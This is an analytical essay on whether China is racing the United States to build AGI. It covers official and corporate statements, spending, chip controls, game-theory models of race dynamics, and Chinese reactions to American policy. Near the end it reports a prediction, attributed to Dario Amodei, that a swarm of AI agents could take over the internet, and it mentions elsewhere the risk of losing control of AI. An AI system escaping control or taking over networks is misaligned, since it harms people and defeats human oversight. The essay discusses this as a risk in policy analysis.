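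The sceptic also points to a later funding round in which China's industry ministry made 通用人工智能 ("general artificial intelligence") a focus, alongside humanoid robots and the metaverse. The ministry described projects to set up data centres with 1,024 graphics processors, the chips that train AI models, when American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

Those who believe China is racing to build AGI find their best evidence in the words of Gao Wen, the head of a state laboratory, who once briefed Xi on AI. In February 2025 he wrote in the *People's Daily* that the world was moving from "weak AI to strong AI" and called AI a "strategic commanding height in great power competition". Sceptics can quote Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, who said that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition". Those who believe in a race dismiss this as diplomacy meant to calm the Americans.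 They may be right, but anyone who accepts every ambitious statement by Chinese officials and discounts every cautious one will conclude that China is racing whether or not it is.

Local government programmes also lend support to the believer's case. In May 2023, Beijing's city government published measures that promised shared computing power and research on "new paths toward AGI". Anhui province had a three-year plan for general AI, and Inner Mongolia held a competition that drew over 120 companies. According to ChinaTalk's sceptic, the details of such programmes mostly concern areas like healthcare, government services and self-driving cars. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* (2026) suggests another reason for caution. Chinese local officials win promotion through visible achievements in fields that the central government favours, so they have a reason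 to put a fashionable label on projects they would have funded anyway.

ChinaTalk judged that the sceptic had the stronger case, particularly about government policy, because there was no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected AGI soon. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke similarly wrote in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers saw current AI as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan told a House of Representatives committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers aimed to use AI as a powerful general-purpose technology, not to achieve AGI. That goal can still be very ambitious. Rebecca Arcesati writes in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that Beijing regards AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology.

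Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", and thinks interest in AGI is spreading upward from scientists to the leadership. Researchers at state-backed laboratories justify work on AGI by presenting it as a contribution to AI+, and some of their ideas have reached the leadership. Zheng Nanning, the professor who briefed the Politburo in April 2025, thinks AGI must sense its physical and social surroundings, act in them and adjust to changes, as well as process data. The Five-Year Plan lists AGI beside technologies that Chinese scientists had already described as steps towards it. This supports Jamestown's account better than Jamestown's own translations do, though it describes scientists persuading a government rather than a government that has already decided.

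### What the companies want

The heads of several leading Chinese AI companies say they are pursuing AGI or superintelligence. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said, "Our destination is AGI." Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu (now also called Z.ai), says the company aims to lead the world and is doing research related to superintelligence. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, announced in early 2025 that AGI was the company's ultimate goal. By September he was calling AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI considers AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years".

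Chinese executives have the same reasons to exaggerate as American ones. Qian notes that Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, gave one of his fullest accounts of the road to AGI just before the company sold shares to the public. But building AGI also makes commercial sense for a company with no wish to beat the United States. Wu has pointed out that wages make up about half of the world's output, so a machine that could do most human work would create the world's largest industry. Liang's and Wu's companies are also competing with each other.

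Other Chinese executives are less interested in AGI. Robin Li of Baidu has said that the most powerful AI is "far from AGI" and that nobody knows how to get there. Ren Zhengfei of Huawei sees China as concerned with practical problems and Americans as interested in philosophical questions about superhuman existence. In early 2026, Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* described Liang and Wu as exceptions in an industry that talks less about AGI than the American one does. It found that Chinese companies compete mainly to make models cheaper, get more people to use them, and put them into phones, cars and robots.

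Chinese companies and scientists who do want AGI often imagine a different kind of system from the one American companies are pursuing. Many researchers at American companies expect AI to improve itself by writing code, whereas many Chinese scientists, according to Qian, think that human-level intelligence needs a body. In Zhang's version, a model that understands the world directs a robot, and the results of the robot's actions are used to train the model again. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) found that state-funded institutes are exploring similar routes. A self-improvement loop that depends on robots should take longer to complete than one that runs entirely in software, so people who expect AGI to come this way have less reason to think that a lead of a few months will be decisive.

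Companies' actions may matter more than their theories. In February 2026 MiniMax, which other Chinese companies regard as purely commercial, claimed that AI was generating 80 per cent of its newly committed code. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported in 2025 that its system had found over 100 new designs for neural networks in two days. Neither described its work as recursive self-improvement, the American name for AI that builds better AI. Qian concludes that foreigners who search Chinese speeches for talk of AGI may miss work that American companies would recognise as leading to it. This also weakens the sceptic's case, much of which depends on what Chinese officials say.

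### Money and computing power

Spending is a better test of commitment than speeches, because it has a cost.

| Who | Commitment | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | $650 billion announced for 2026 | $650 billion |
| Bank of China | 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) over five years, announced in January 2025 | $28 billion |
| Alibaba | 380 billion yuan ($52.4 billion) over three years, announced in February 2025 | $17.5 billion |
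| China's National AI Industry Investment Fund | 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) in total | Not stated |

The American total comes from Brookings, the two large Chinese commitments from ChinaTalk, and the state fund from American Affairs. The gap has probably grown since then, because Tom's Hardware (2026) put the four American companies' plans at about $725 billion after their first-quarter results. Even using the lower Brookings total, Alibaba's average is about a ninth of what each American company plans to spend. The table understates Chinese spending because it leaves out ByteDance, Tencent and Huawei, but adding a few companies that spend as much as Alibaba would not close the gap. Some of the money on both sides is for things other than AGI. The American companies also build data centres for ordinary cloud customers, and Bank of China's programme covers robots, new materials and low-altitude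 aircraft.

Private investors were not making up the difference. Singer reports that venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups fell to $4.7 billion in the second quarter of 2025, the lowest in a decade.

China's shortage of advanced chips may explain part of the gap. ChinaTalk's believer argues that Chinese companies would build clusters of 100,000 chips if American export controls let them buy enough. The sceptic replies that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, by one estimate, but scattered them among small clusters, many of which were underused. This reply is more convincing about the state than about the companies, because DeepSeek cannot take chips from other companies' data centres. The central government could arrange to pool chips, and it already directs computing work from the coastal cities to data centres in the west. But it does not appear to have gathered the chips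 for a single large attempt to build AGI.

After Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chips, Beijing limited imports of them to protect its own chip industry, Brookings reports. If Chinese leaders thought that AGI was two years away and would decide who dominated the world, they would presumably want every good chip they could get. Limiting imports makes more sense if they expect a longer contest, in which an independent supply of chips will matter more than a faster start. This is strong evidence that Chinese leaders don't think AGI is close, but weaker evidence that they don't want it eventually.

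China's will to build AGI is also hard to separate from its access to chips. Qian suggests that a shortage of computing power gives Chinese researchers a reason to favour theories of AGI in which computing power matters less and China's factories and robots matter more. A larger supply of chips might therefore change what they believe about AGI, as well as what they can build.

### Could there be a secret project?

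All this evidence is public, and a government racing to build AGI might hide its efforts. Hannas and colleagues admitted in 2022 that they could have overlooked an important development in a provincial laboratory, or one "hiding in plain sight".

Beijing could hide a small AGI project more easily than a large one. A project on the American scale would need so many chips, so much electricity and so many well-known researchers that outsiders would probably notice some of them missing from elsewhere. If China did add a million AI chips in 2024, a smaller project with a cluster of 100,000 would have used only a tenth of that year's supply, and Chinese engineers are good at getting results from limited hardware. Nobody can rule out such a project from public documents, but there is no positive evidence of one, and it would have to be much more efficient than the American companies to compete with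 them on so much less computing power.

### Has Beijing changed its mind in 2026?

ChinaTalk said in 2025 that it would reconsider if the government or large investors radically centralised resources and changed their tone in public. The tone has changed somewhat, with the mention of AGI in the Five-Year Plan. American Affairs argues that there are new reasons to believe Party officials take superintelligence seriously, but that the central government has not yet chosen a single approach to AI.

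The evidence from the second half of 2026 is thin but consistent with this. In late August, CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) reported that AGI was moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but was not yet the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be. Chongqing's AI plan to 2030, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), published at the end of July, repeats the national target of 90 per cent uptake for smart devices and agents and sets another for the size of the local AI industry. The city's officials seem to have understood their instructions to be about adoption.

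Several of China's best AI companies very likely want to build AGI, but it is much less certain that they expect it soon. They say they are pursuing it as much for money and scientific ambition as to get ahead of the United States. The Chinese state was probably not racing to build AGI when Americans began to say it was, and it probably still was not in August 2026. The judgement about August 2026 is less certain because Beijing has begun to name AGI as something worth exploring and because a modest secret project would leave few traces. What Xi and his colleagues privately believe about AGI is least certain of all, and a change in their beliefs might not appear in a published plan until well after they had acted on it.

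## How could fear of a rival start a race that neither side wants?

Suppose neither the US nor China would race for AGI if it were sure the other would hold back. They might still race, because neither can be sure. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show how much doubt is enough to start a race and how talk of a race could add to that doubt.

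### How much trust restraint requires

Suppose two countries each decide once, without seeing the other's decision, whether to restrain themselves or race. The table gives one country's payoffs, and the other's are the same. Higher numbers are better, and all of them are illustrative.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | a = 4 | s = 0 |
| **Race** | b = 3 | c = 2 |

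Each country does best if both hold back. A country that races alone gains a lead but risks losing control of AI it built in a hurry. If both race, both run that risk and neither can count on a lead. The worst result for a country is to hold back while its rival pulls ahead. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each country will hold back if it feels assured that the other will. It and its close variants are also called the stag hunt, the coordination game and the trust dilemma.

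Let p be the probability, in one country's view, that its rival will restrain itself. The country can then expect pa + (1 − p)s from restraint and pb + (1 − p)c from racing. Restraint is at least as good when

p(a − b) ≥ (1 − p)(c − s).

The left side is the benefit of joining a rival that holds back, and the right side is the cost of holding back when the rival does not, each weighted by its probability. Rearranging gives the least trust that makes restraint worthwhile:

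p ≥ (c − s) / ((a − b) + (c − s)).

With the numbers in the table, this threshold is 2 / (1 + 2), or two-thirds. A country that thinks its rival is 60 per cent likely to hold back should therefore race, since it can expect 2.6 from racing and 2.4 from holding back. Two countries could both race, and get 2 each instead of 4, even if each thinks the other will probably hold back.

### What talk of a race changes

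Talk of a race can lower p, the chance each side gives to the other's restraint. Suppose Chinese leaders put p at 80 per cent. They expect a payoff of 3.2 from restraint and 2.8 from racing, so they hold back. If speeches about winning then make them suspect that the Americans are already racing, and p falls to 60 per cent, racing becomes the better choice. American officials see China speed up, their own p falls below two-thirds, and they race too, even though neither country's wishes have changed.

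Chinese leaders could fear a race even if they don't think Americans want one. They only need to think that Americans expect China to race, because a country that expects a race has reason to start early. Americans can reason the same way about China, so each side's guesses about the other's fear can increase its own.

Talk can also lower s. If Chinese leaders start to believe that the loser will be dominated permanently, s might fall from 0 to −4, which raises the threshold to 6/7, or about 86 per cent. Leaders who still put the chance of American restraint at 80 per cent will now race, even though their trust in the United States hasn't changed. At s = −100, they would have to be 99 per cent sure of American restraint, and no rival can offer that much assurance.

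Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, see a precedent in the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which meant that defeat was worse than the risk of nuclear war. They fear that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI.

### When the narrative stops mattering

Now raise b from 3 to 5, so that a country would rather race alone than have both sides hold back. If its rival holds back, the country gets 5 by racing instead of 4. If its rival races, it gets 2 by racing instead of 0. Racing is therefore best at every value of p. Both countries race and get 2, though both would prefer the 4 they would get if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and telling either country that the other is racing cannot change its decision.

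The dispute over racing narratives is partly about which game the two countries are playing. Critics who call the narrative self-fulfilling assume something like an assurance game. Those who say that China will race regardless of US actions assume that China, at least, has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that any arms-control agreement around superintelligence would be "extremely unstable" because the temptation to break away and seize a decisive advantage would be too great.

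But b is a belief. Someone who persuades a government that the winner of the race will take everything may raise its b from 3 to 5 and turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. Reassuring that government about its rival's intentions would then no longer stop it from racing. The narrative would have helped cause the race, even though it no longer affected either side's choice.

At the other extreme, racing might be so dangerous that a country should hold back even if its rival does not. In *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, written for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz quotes an argument that AI is a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either crosses the finish line. If leaders believed this, s would be no worse than c, and they would gain nothing by joining a race. Beliefs about the rival's intentions matter only between these extremes, when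 a is greater than b and c is greater than s.

### What decides which game it is

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the think tank RAND, derived the payoffs from beliefs about AGI. In their model, two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one, and exactly one of them will build AGI. The first to do so gets A, and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a chance x of being first, which is less than a half. Acceleration by either country imposes a cost on both, here D, for dangers such as uncontrolled AGI or war. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

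(0.5 − x)(A − B) > D

and an assurance game when D is larger than the left side. The left side is what a country gains, before counting the danger, by accelerating while its rival does not.

Suppose that A is 10, B is 2 and x is a quarter. The gain is then 0.25 × 8, or 2. If D is 1, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. If D is 3, they are in an assurance game, and the earlier formula again gives a threshold of 2/3. In general the threshold is the gain divided by D, so leaders need less trust in each other when they think haste is more dangerous. Despite their title, Abraham and colleagues conclude only that the AGI race is a prisoner's dilemma if both governments think the rewards of being first outweigh the danger.

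*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, puts more weight on the chance of disaster. In the post's model, a country that builds superintelligence alone wins unless it loses control of the system, and if neither country builds it, nothing happens. If a disaster would be nine times as bad as victory would be good, a 10 per cent chance of disaster is enough to make mutual restraint stable in this model. The post responds to the commentator Hunter Ash, who argued that the chance would have to be well above 50 per cent. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent or more, but they run companies, and nobody has published a comparable estimate from Xi or Trump.

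The post adds that the prospect of losing the race, however bad, never turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. In the RAND model it can, because a lower B widens the gap between first and second place. The results differ because mutual restraint in the post means that nobody builds superintelligence, so nobody can lose. In the RAND model, one country still builds AGI when both go slowly, and each has an even chance of losing. Talk of permanent domination should therefore do more harm to an agreement to go slowly than to an agreement not to build the technology at all.

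*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that each choose between pausing work on superintelligence and racing with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. That figure comes from surveys of AI researchers, who disagree widely. Racing is the only stable outcome when the countries are nearly level and do not fear catastrophe enough. As they come to fear losing control more, each may prefer to pause if it trusts the other to do the same, and eventually to pause whatever the other does. A smaller benefit from winning, or greater doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence, also makes a pause easier to sustain. In some cases, the leader wants to pause but the laggard sees a chance to overtake. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence.

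A leader who believes that AGI would bring military dominance may still have reason not to race. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the same belief implies a race would be extremely dangerous, because it would raise the risks of great-power war and of losing control of the AI. They conclude that states which put survival first face a trust dilemma. Their reasoning is sound if leaders notice both the advantage and the danger, but a leader who hears only about the advantage will see a prisoner's dilemma instead.

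### Does it help to know more about the rival?

A country can also race more or less carefully. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) assumes that several teams are racing to build the first powerful AI and asks how much safety they would give up. Each team in the model has a capability drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and picks a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety, wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" if a rival's AI succeeds. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

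Surprisingly, more information can raise the risk of disaster. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2, the paper's formulas give a risk of zero if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own. The risk is 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if each knows both. A team that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut safety to stay ahead, and the rival has a reason to do the same. But Armstrong and colleagues note that when enmity is low and raw capability matters little, it can be safer for every team to know all the teams' capabilities than to know only its own.

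In this model, halving the teams' enmity lowers the risk from 42 per cent to 23 per cent when each team knows both teams' capabilities. A narrative that makes a rival's victory seem unbearable could therefore raise the risk even if it had no part in starting the race.

The finding about information depends partly on the assumption that the team with the best score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) allowed for luck and found that the risk is lower when both countries' capabilities are public than when each knows only its own, except in races where a small lead almost guarantees victory. When capabilities are public, countries often discover that they are far apart and compete less. If a small lead in AGI does not almost guarantee victory, an accurate account of how much less China spends on computing power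 might ease fears in Washington, while warnings that China is about to catch up would increase them.

A little experimental evidence suggests that such warnings could be dangerous. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development in a game of at least five rounds, and falling behind led them to take more risks. Players in a laboratory game are a poor substitute for Chinese or American leaders, but an official who believes that the country is losing may be similarly tempted.

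Specialists in international security disagree about whether uncertainty is the main danger. In one chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest risk of miscalculation comes from a long period in which states cannot tell how far their rivals have got. A faster and more open race might therefore be safer. In another chapter, Miles Brundage replies that speed itself makes companies and countries cut corners.

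The effect of information about a rival depends on whether it concerns the rival's abilities or its choices. Learning that a rival is close behind can make a country hurry. In an assurance game, seeing the rival hold back should lead the country to do the same, because joint restraint brings it 4 and racing alone brings only 3. In a prisoner's dilemma, seeing that restraint gives the country a reason to race, because racing alone brings 5 instead of 4. Inspections that confirm restraint could therefore prevent a race in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma they would need a penalty to back them up.

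### Should a country talk tough?

In his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Robert Jervis contrasted two models of hostility between countries. In the spiral model, which describes a security dilemma, each country mistakes the other's defensive moves for aggression, and the remedy is reassurance. In the deterrence model, one country wants to expand and looks for weakness in its rival, so concessions encourage it and firmness restrains it. Supporters of the spiral model tend to cite the approach to war in 1914, while supporters of the deterrence model tend to cite the appeasement of Hitler in the 1930s. The same speech about beating China could therefore start a race or prevent one, depending on what China's leaders want.

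In terms of the payoffs above, a spiral is likely if China prefers mutual restraint but is unsure of the United States. Tough American talk then lowers China's p and may push it into racing. If China instead prefers racing alone to mutual restraint, American reassurance gives it an opportunity to do so, and only the prospect of an American response can deter it. If Beijing believes the United States would quickly detect a Chinese race and join in, it would expect racing to bring 2 instead of 5, which is worse than the 4 from mutual restraint.

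This kind of deterrence requires a conditional threat, in which the United States threatens to race if China does and promises to hold back if China holds back. Saying "America must win" instead implies that the United States will race whatever China does, which gives China no reason for restraint in either game. A conditional threat might work on both kinds of rival, because the promise to hold back would reassure a nervous one. It would be much less useful if a lead of a few months were decisive, since the American response might then come too late.

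In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller considers the related problem of how to dissuade a rival from attacking an AGI project. A state can make an attack likely to fail, threaten to retaliate, or make peace more attractive by offering openness or shared technology. He argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, regardless of what it can actually do. Public claims about AGI therefore matter more, but only if foreign leaders take them seriously.

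### Why Beijing might ignore the words

Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it does not directly change the speaker's payoff or bind the speaker. Listeners have reason to discount such a statement if the speaker would have made it whether or not it was true. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that this can apply even to a promise to cooperate in an assurance game. In the example above, a country that secretly intends to race gets 3 if its rival restrains itself and 2 if its rival races. It would therefore promise restraint just as readily as an honest country would, so its rival learns very little from the promise.

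A country's announcement that it is racing should be easier to believe. Washington does better in both games if China restrains itself, so it has no reason to alarm Beijing by falsely claiming to race. But such announcements are seldom aimed mainly at Beijing. Some of the American companies that warn of a race would presumably do so whether or not they believed in it. Chinese leaders who understand this might treat much of the racing narrative as salesmanship and leave p unchanged.

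Actions that require a sacrifice are harder to dismiss. When a government restricts chip exports, its own companies lose sales, so a rival can infer that the government cares about keeping its lead, though not that it is racing to AGI. Abraham and colleagues recommend ways for each government to verify the other's actions, for much the same reason.

Claims about the stakes may persuade Chinese leaders more easily than claims about American intentions. They would have to trust Americans to believe that the United States will hold back, but the technical argument alone could convince them that the loser of an AGI race will be dominated forever, and they can ask their own scientists about it. The narrative may therefore affect China's view of the stakes (s) more than its view of American intentions (p), even if Beijing distrusts everyone who repeats it.

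### What the model leaves out

The model treats each country as a single decision-maker, but neither government is united, and private companies do much of the work. If American companies race one another for customers, Washington cannot choose restraint without regulating them. Beijing would see American AI speeding up regardless of what American officials wanted, so its p could fall even without a racing narrative.

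Governments may also learn late about each other's progress. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes a model in which AI companies' internal systems become visible only after a delay. A government that judged its rival by released products would be reacting to decisions made months earlier, and might keep racing after the other side had slowed down.

Real countries also choose more than once. Abraham and colleagues extended their model to many rounds. AGI might arrive in any round and end the game, and until then both countries earn ordinary returns from AI. In the simplest version, each country keeps to one pace throughout. Restraint can then be stable even with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, if the cautious pace brings high enough returns before AGI arrives. With the earlier numbers and D = 1, those returns must exceed the returns from acceleration by at least 1 per round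 if AGI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving each round, but by only about 0.11 if the chance is 10 per cent. Claims that AGI is imminent can therefore make cooperation harder, even if they don't mention China.

It is far from clear that a country would gain more from caution than from speed. Even if it would not, the threat of a permanent race can sustain restraint when countries can respond to each other's past behaviour, provided that AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and that countries do better in the meantime if both are cautious than if both accelerate. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise found that cooperation might become possible once a model includes risks that accumulate on the way to AGI.

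A country that holds back and falls behind may also be able to catch up, which raises s. If s rises from 0 to 1 in the original game, the threshold falls from two-thirds to a half. The chance to copy the leader's AI, or a believable promise from the leader to share the benefits, could have a similar effect.

Nobody outside the two governments knows what numbers their leaders would put in the table, and the leaders may never have thought in these terms. The best available evidence is what each government has done after the other spoke or acted.

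## How has China responded to what the United States says and does?

Chinese ministries often complain about American measures within days, but these complaints don't show that China has decided to race, and Beijing has usually had several reasons for what it did next. Dates help to separate those reasons, because a plan that took officials months to write cannot be a response to a speech given the week before it was released.

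### AlphaGo and the 2017 plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London subsidiary DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game played in China for over two thousand years. In October the Obama White House published a report on AI policy and another on AI research strategy. AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017, and in July the State Council issued its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Kai-Fu Lee, a Beijing investor who once ran Google's business in China, called AlphaGo's victories a "Sputnik moment" for China in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*.

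If Lee is right, the plan was partly a reaction to a Western achievement rather than to a racing narrative. DeepMind was demonstrating a technology, and the White House wrote mostly about research funding, regulation and jobs. China was also already making AI policy. The State Council had included AI in its "Internet Plus" policy in 2015, and four government bodies issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016, five months before the White House reports. AlphaGo may explain why the 2017 plan was so ambitious, but it cannot explain why China had an AI policy. The episode fits the rival explanation that the technology's promise is enough to make governments act.

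### Controls and reprisals

Chinese leaders had something more concrete to react to in October 2022, when the US Commerce Department introduced its chip controls. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, a legal commentary, the controls were meant to keep China from acquiring chips and supercomputer parts that could help modernise its army. A year later the department extended them to less capable chips and more kinds of chip-making equipment. It also widened its licensing requirements to 43 countries so that China could not buy through middlemen.

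Three weeks before the first controls, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in a speech that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Triolo writes in The Cairo Review that Sullivan set the stage for two years of steady regulation by linking computing power to national security. Because the speech and the controls came so close together, a Chinese official who became alarmed that autumn could have been reacting to either.

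Beijing's formal responses are easier to match to their causes:

| American measure | Chinese response | Time between |
|---|---|---|
| First sweeping chip controls, 7 October 2022 | Complaint to the World Trade Organization | Nine weeks |
| Wider controls on chip-making equipment and memory chips, 2 December 2024 | Ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the US | One day |
| Extension of controls to subsidiaries of listed companies, 29 September 2025 | Protest, then wider Chinese controls on rare earths | Ten days to the new controls |
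| Controls on renting chips remotely, 16 November 2026 | Protest and a threat of "necessary measures" | One day |

The September 2025 rule covered any company at least half owned by one already on the American control list. *Beijing's anger at 'extremely malicious' US move to ramp up pressure* (Liu, 2025) quotes the Chinese commerce ministry's demand that Washington stop its "unreasonable suppression of Chinese companies". The ministry was objecting to the treatment of those companies, not to American statements about AGI. It named the rule again in October when defending its new controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics.

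These responses look like moves in a trade dispute rather than steps towards AGI, and either government can drop its measures in exchange for concessions. In October 2025, the two governments agreed in Kuala Lumpur to suspend some of their tariffs and other restrictions for about a year. In September 2026 they extended the truce to 10 January 2027, according to China's Ministry of Commerce (2026).

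China's most important restrictions on rare earths were more likely a response to American tariffs than to the chip controls. Beijing imposed them in April 2025, two days after Donald Trump announced sweeping tariffs. As of May 2025, Triolo counted China's rare earth restrictions among the harms of American AI policy, which probably overstates the effect of the chip controls.

China's effort to make its own chips is a better candidate for a lasting response. It began before the 2022 controls, and Huawei, the company at its centre, already had a reason to take part because Washington had blacklisted it in 2019. The controls probably changed the behaviour of Huawei's potential customers more than the Chinese government's. While Chinese AI companies could buy Nvidia's best chips, few had a reason to use weaker Chinese ones. By giving them a reason, the controls brought Chinese chipmakers customers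 that years of subsidies had not.

At least once, American words seem to have changed Chinese policy without a new US restriction. In July 2025, Washington agreed to let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, after blocking them in April. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The next month, the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Chinese leaders had found his remarks insulting and that regulators had then discouraged companies from buying the chip. The regulators also had other motives, including worries about hidden tracking features and a wish to help Chinese chipmakers. If the report is accurate, an American boast led China to turn down chips that would have sped up its AI companies. At least in the short term, that is the opposite of what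 we would expect if racing talk were a self-fulfilling prophecy.

### DeepSeek and the American alarm

The last link in the causal chain is the American reaction to Chinese progress, and the clearest example is the reaction to DeepSeek. On 20 January 2025 the company released R1, a model that works through problems step by step and is free for anyone to download. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry.

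Washington blocked sales of the H20 less than three months later. A connection is plausible because the H20 was good at running trained models, and models like R1 need a lot of computing power while they reason. Triolo writes that the US government saw the H20 as the last chokepoint in hardware for this reason. But Biden's officials had been tightening the same controls for more than two years, and in April 2025 the two countries were also in a trade war.

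Other American measures came too early to be reactions to the alarm. On 21 January, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. On 23 January, Trump ordered his officials to write the AI Action Plan. R1 probably strengthened a policy Washington had already chosen.

Some Americans drew the same conclusion without being alarmed. Triolo reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2025 that people had overestimated DeepSeek, but that with unlimited computing power it "might become a closer competitor". Anthropic wanted to keep the controls. People who thought R1 was a triumph could take it as proof that China was catching up and stricter controls were needed, while those who thought it overrated could take it as proof that the existing controls were working. Since both views could support controls, it is hard to argue that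 either view caused the policy.

R1 may itself have been partly a response to American pressure. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips, not money, was his company's problem, and its engineers became known for getting more from the chips they had. Triolo cites DeepSeek and Huawei to argue that the arms race to AGI now looks like a self-fulfilling prophecy. His examples show that export controls failed to stop two determined companies, but not that the controls made them determined. Liang's investment fund had bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips for AI research by 2021, before the controls existed.

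Beijing had also noticed DeepSeek before Americans became alarmed about it, which complicates the idea that their alarm led Beijing to value the company. Liang was a guest at Premier Li Qiang's meeting with experts and business leaders on the day R1 came out, a week before the panic on Wall Street. Xi Jinping then included him in a more prominent gathering of entrepreneurs on 17 February. The alarm may have raised Liang's standing between the two meetings.

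### A complaint in Shanghai

The White House published the AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, three days before the World AI Conference opened in Shanghai. Samm Sacks of New America, who attended the conference, told Transformer that a Chinese participant in one session had brought up the plan's opening line about a race for "global dominance". The participant said it made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

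The racing narrative could weaken safety policy in China even if it doesn't start a race. Chinese policy on AI safety depends partly on arguments between officials, scientists and companies. Those who want caution have a weaker case if their opponents can say that the Americans have announced a plan to dominate.

The evidence for this is one unnamed participant's remark, reported by an American critic of the race framing. The participant may have chosen an argument that would appeal to foreign guests. However, the same thing has happened publicly in the United States. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI alongside two Chinese scientists in 2026, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Doug Kelly, who runs the Meta-funded American Edge Project, said that lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into" a Chinese propaganda campaign.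 Chinese advocates of cooperation have probably faced similar accusations at times.

Beijing responded officially by presenting itself as the cooperative power. At the conference Li Qiang proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI, which China founded in July 2026, according to a BBC report relayed by the Ukrainian news site 24tv.ua. Li's officials can hardly have prepared the proposal in the three days after the Action Plan was released, so the Plan did not cause it. The State Council issued its AI+ plan a month after the conference, but must have started preparing it earlier too. The Action Plan's language may have made the Chinese offer more attractive to other governments, which gives Beijing a reason to quote American talk of dominance without matching it.

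### How Beijing read the calls to slow down

Calls to slow AI development might reassure China if talk of a race alarms it. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling for slower development of the most advanced AI. He predicted that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers slowed down, and wrote that slowing down worldwide would require cooperation with China. He also warned that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world" and urged Washington to keep its controls on chips and chip-making equipment. Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported the call to slow down.

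Chinese state media concentrated on the controls. The next day, an editorial in the state newspaper Global Times called the essay "a 'Cold War playbook' for the AI sector", as quoted in the Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). On 14 September, a journalist asked the foreign ministry about the essay. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper the governance of AI, according to the translation in Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity* translates "fear-mongering" as "spreading threat narratives". Guo announced no change in Chinese policy.

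Guo's answer is good evidence that Beijing notices American rhetoric as well as American controls, but it doesn't show that the rhetoric changed anyone's mind there. On the day Amodei's essay appeared, a senior Chinese security official published one accusing "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere. The official presumably wrote it before anyone in Beijing had read Amodei's, and already thought of the United States as an obstacle.

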